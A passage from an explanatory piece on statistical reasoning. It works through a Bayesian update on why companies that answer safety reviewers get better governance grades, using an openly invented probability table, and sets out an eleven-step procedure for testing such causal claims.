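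Bayes' rule gives the method. The probability of each explanation H after seeing evidence D is:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(H)\,P(D \mid H)}{\sum_k P(H_k)\,P(D \mid H_k)}$$

Suppose a company answers for the first time in the next edition. The analyst predicts whether its governance grade will rise by at least one step more than its current-harms grade. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Main cause of the gap | Probability before | Chance of the larger rise | Probability after |
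|---|---|---|---|
| Answers supply evidence | 30% | 60% | 56% |
| Better-run companies answer | 60% | 20% | 38% |
| Answering is itself an indicator | 10% | 20% | 6% |

If the larger rise occurs, the probability that answers supply evidence goes from 30% to 56%. Otherwise it falls to 18%. Evidence changes the probability more when the numbers in the middle column are further apart, and not at all when they are equal.

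The analyst should write that column down before the grades come out, because someone who already knows the result can always find a reason why a favourite explanation made it likely. Publishing the predictions also lets critics object to the 60% or the 20% before they know which numbers would help their side. People who start with different probabilities may still disagree afterwards, but they can agree on which explanation the evidence favours and roughly how strongly.

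### A procedure for any such claim

1. State the treatment, the outcome and the cases. "Safe companies are open with reviewers" could be about nine companies, 37 indicators or four editions.
2. Find out how each case entered the data, and who is missing.
3. Check whether the outcome already contains the treatment, and estimate how much of the correlation that could produce.
4. Count the independent cases. If the treatment belongs to the company, use the number of companies or the effective sample size.
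5. Test for chance with a permutation test, and allow for the other traits, dates and measures that somebody could have tried.
6. Draw a diagram for each rival explanation, including reverse causation and a common cause, and mark which came first wherever the dates are known.
7. Look for companies that changed the treatment and compare them with companies that didn't. List what else changed at the same time.
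8. Look for an outcome that the treatment should not affect, and see whether it shows the same gap.
9. Adjust for the confounders that can be measured, but not for steps on the path from treatment to outcome. Then calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be, and compare it with a measured one.
10. Work out the bounds without exchangeability, and add assumptions one by one until the range is narrow enough for the decision at hand. If it takes an assumption that nobody would defend, the data can't support the decision.
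11. Write down what each remaining explanation predicts about the next release, edition or policy change, with probabilities, and update them when the result arrives.
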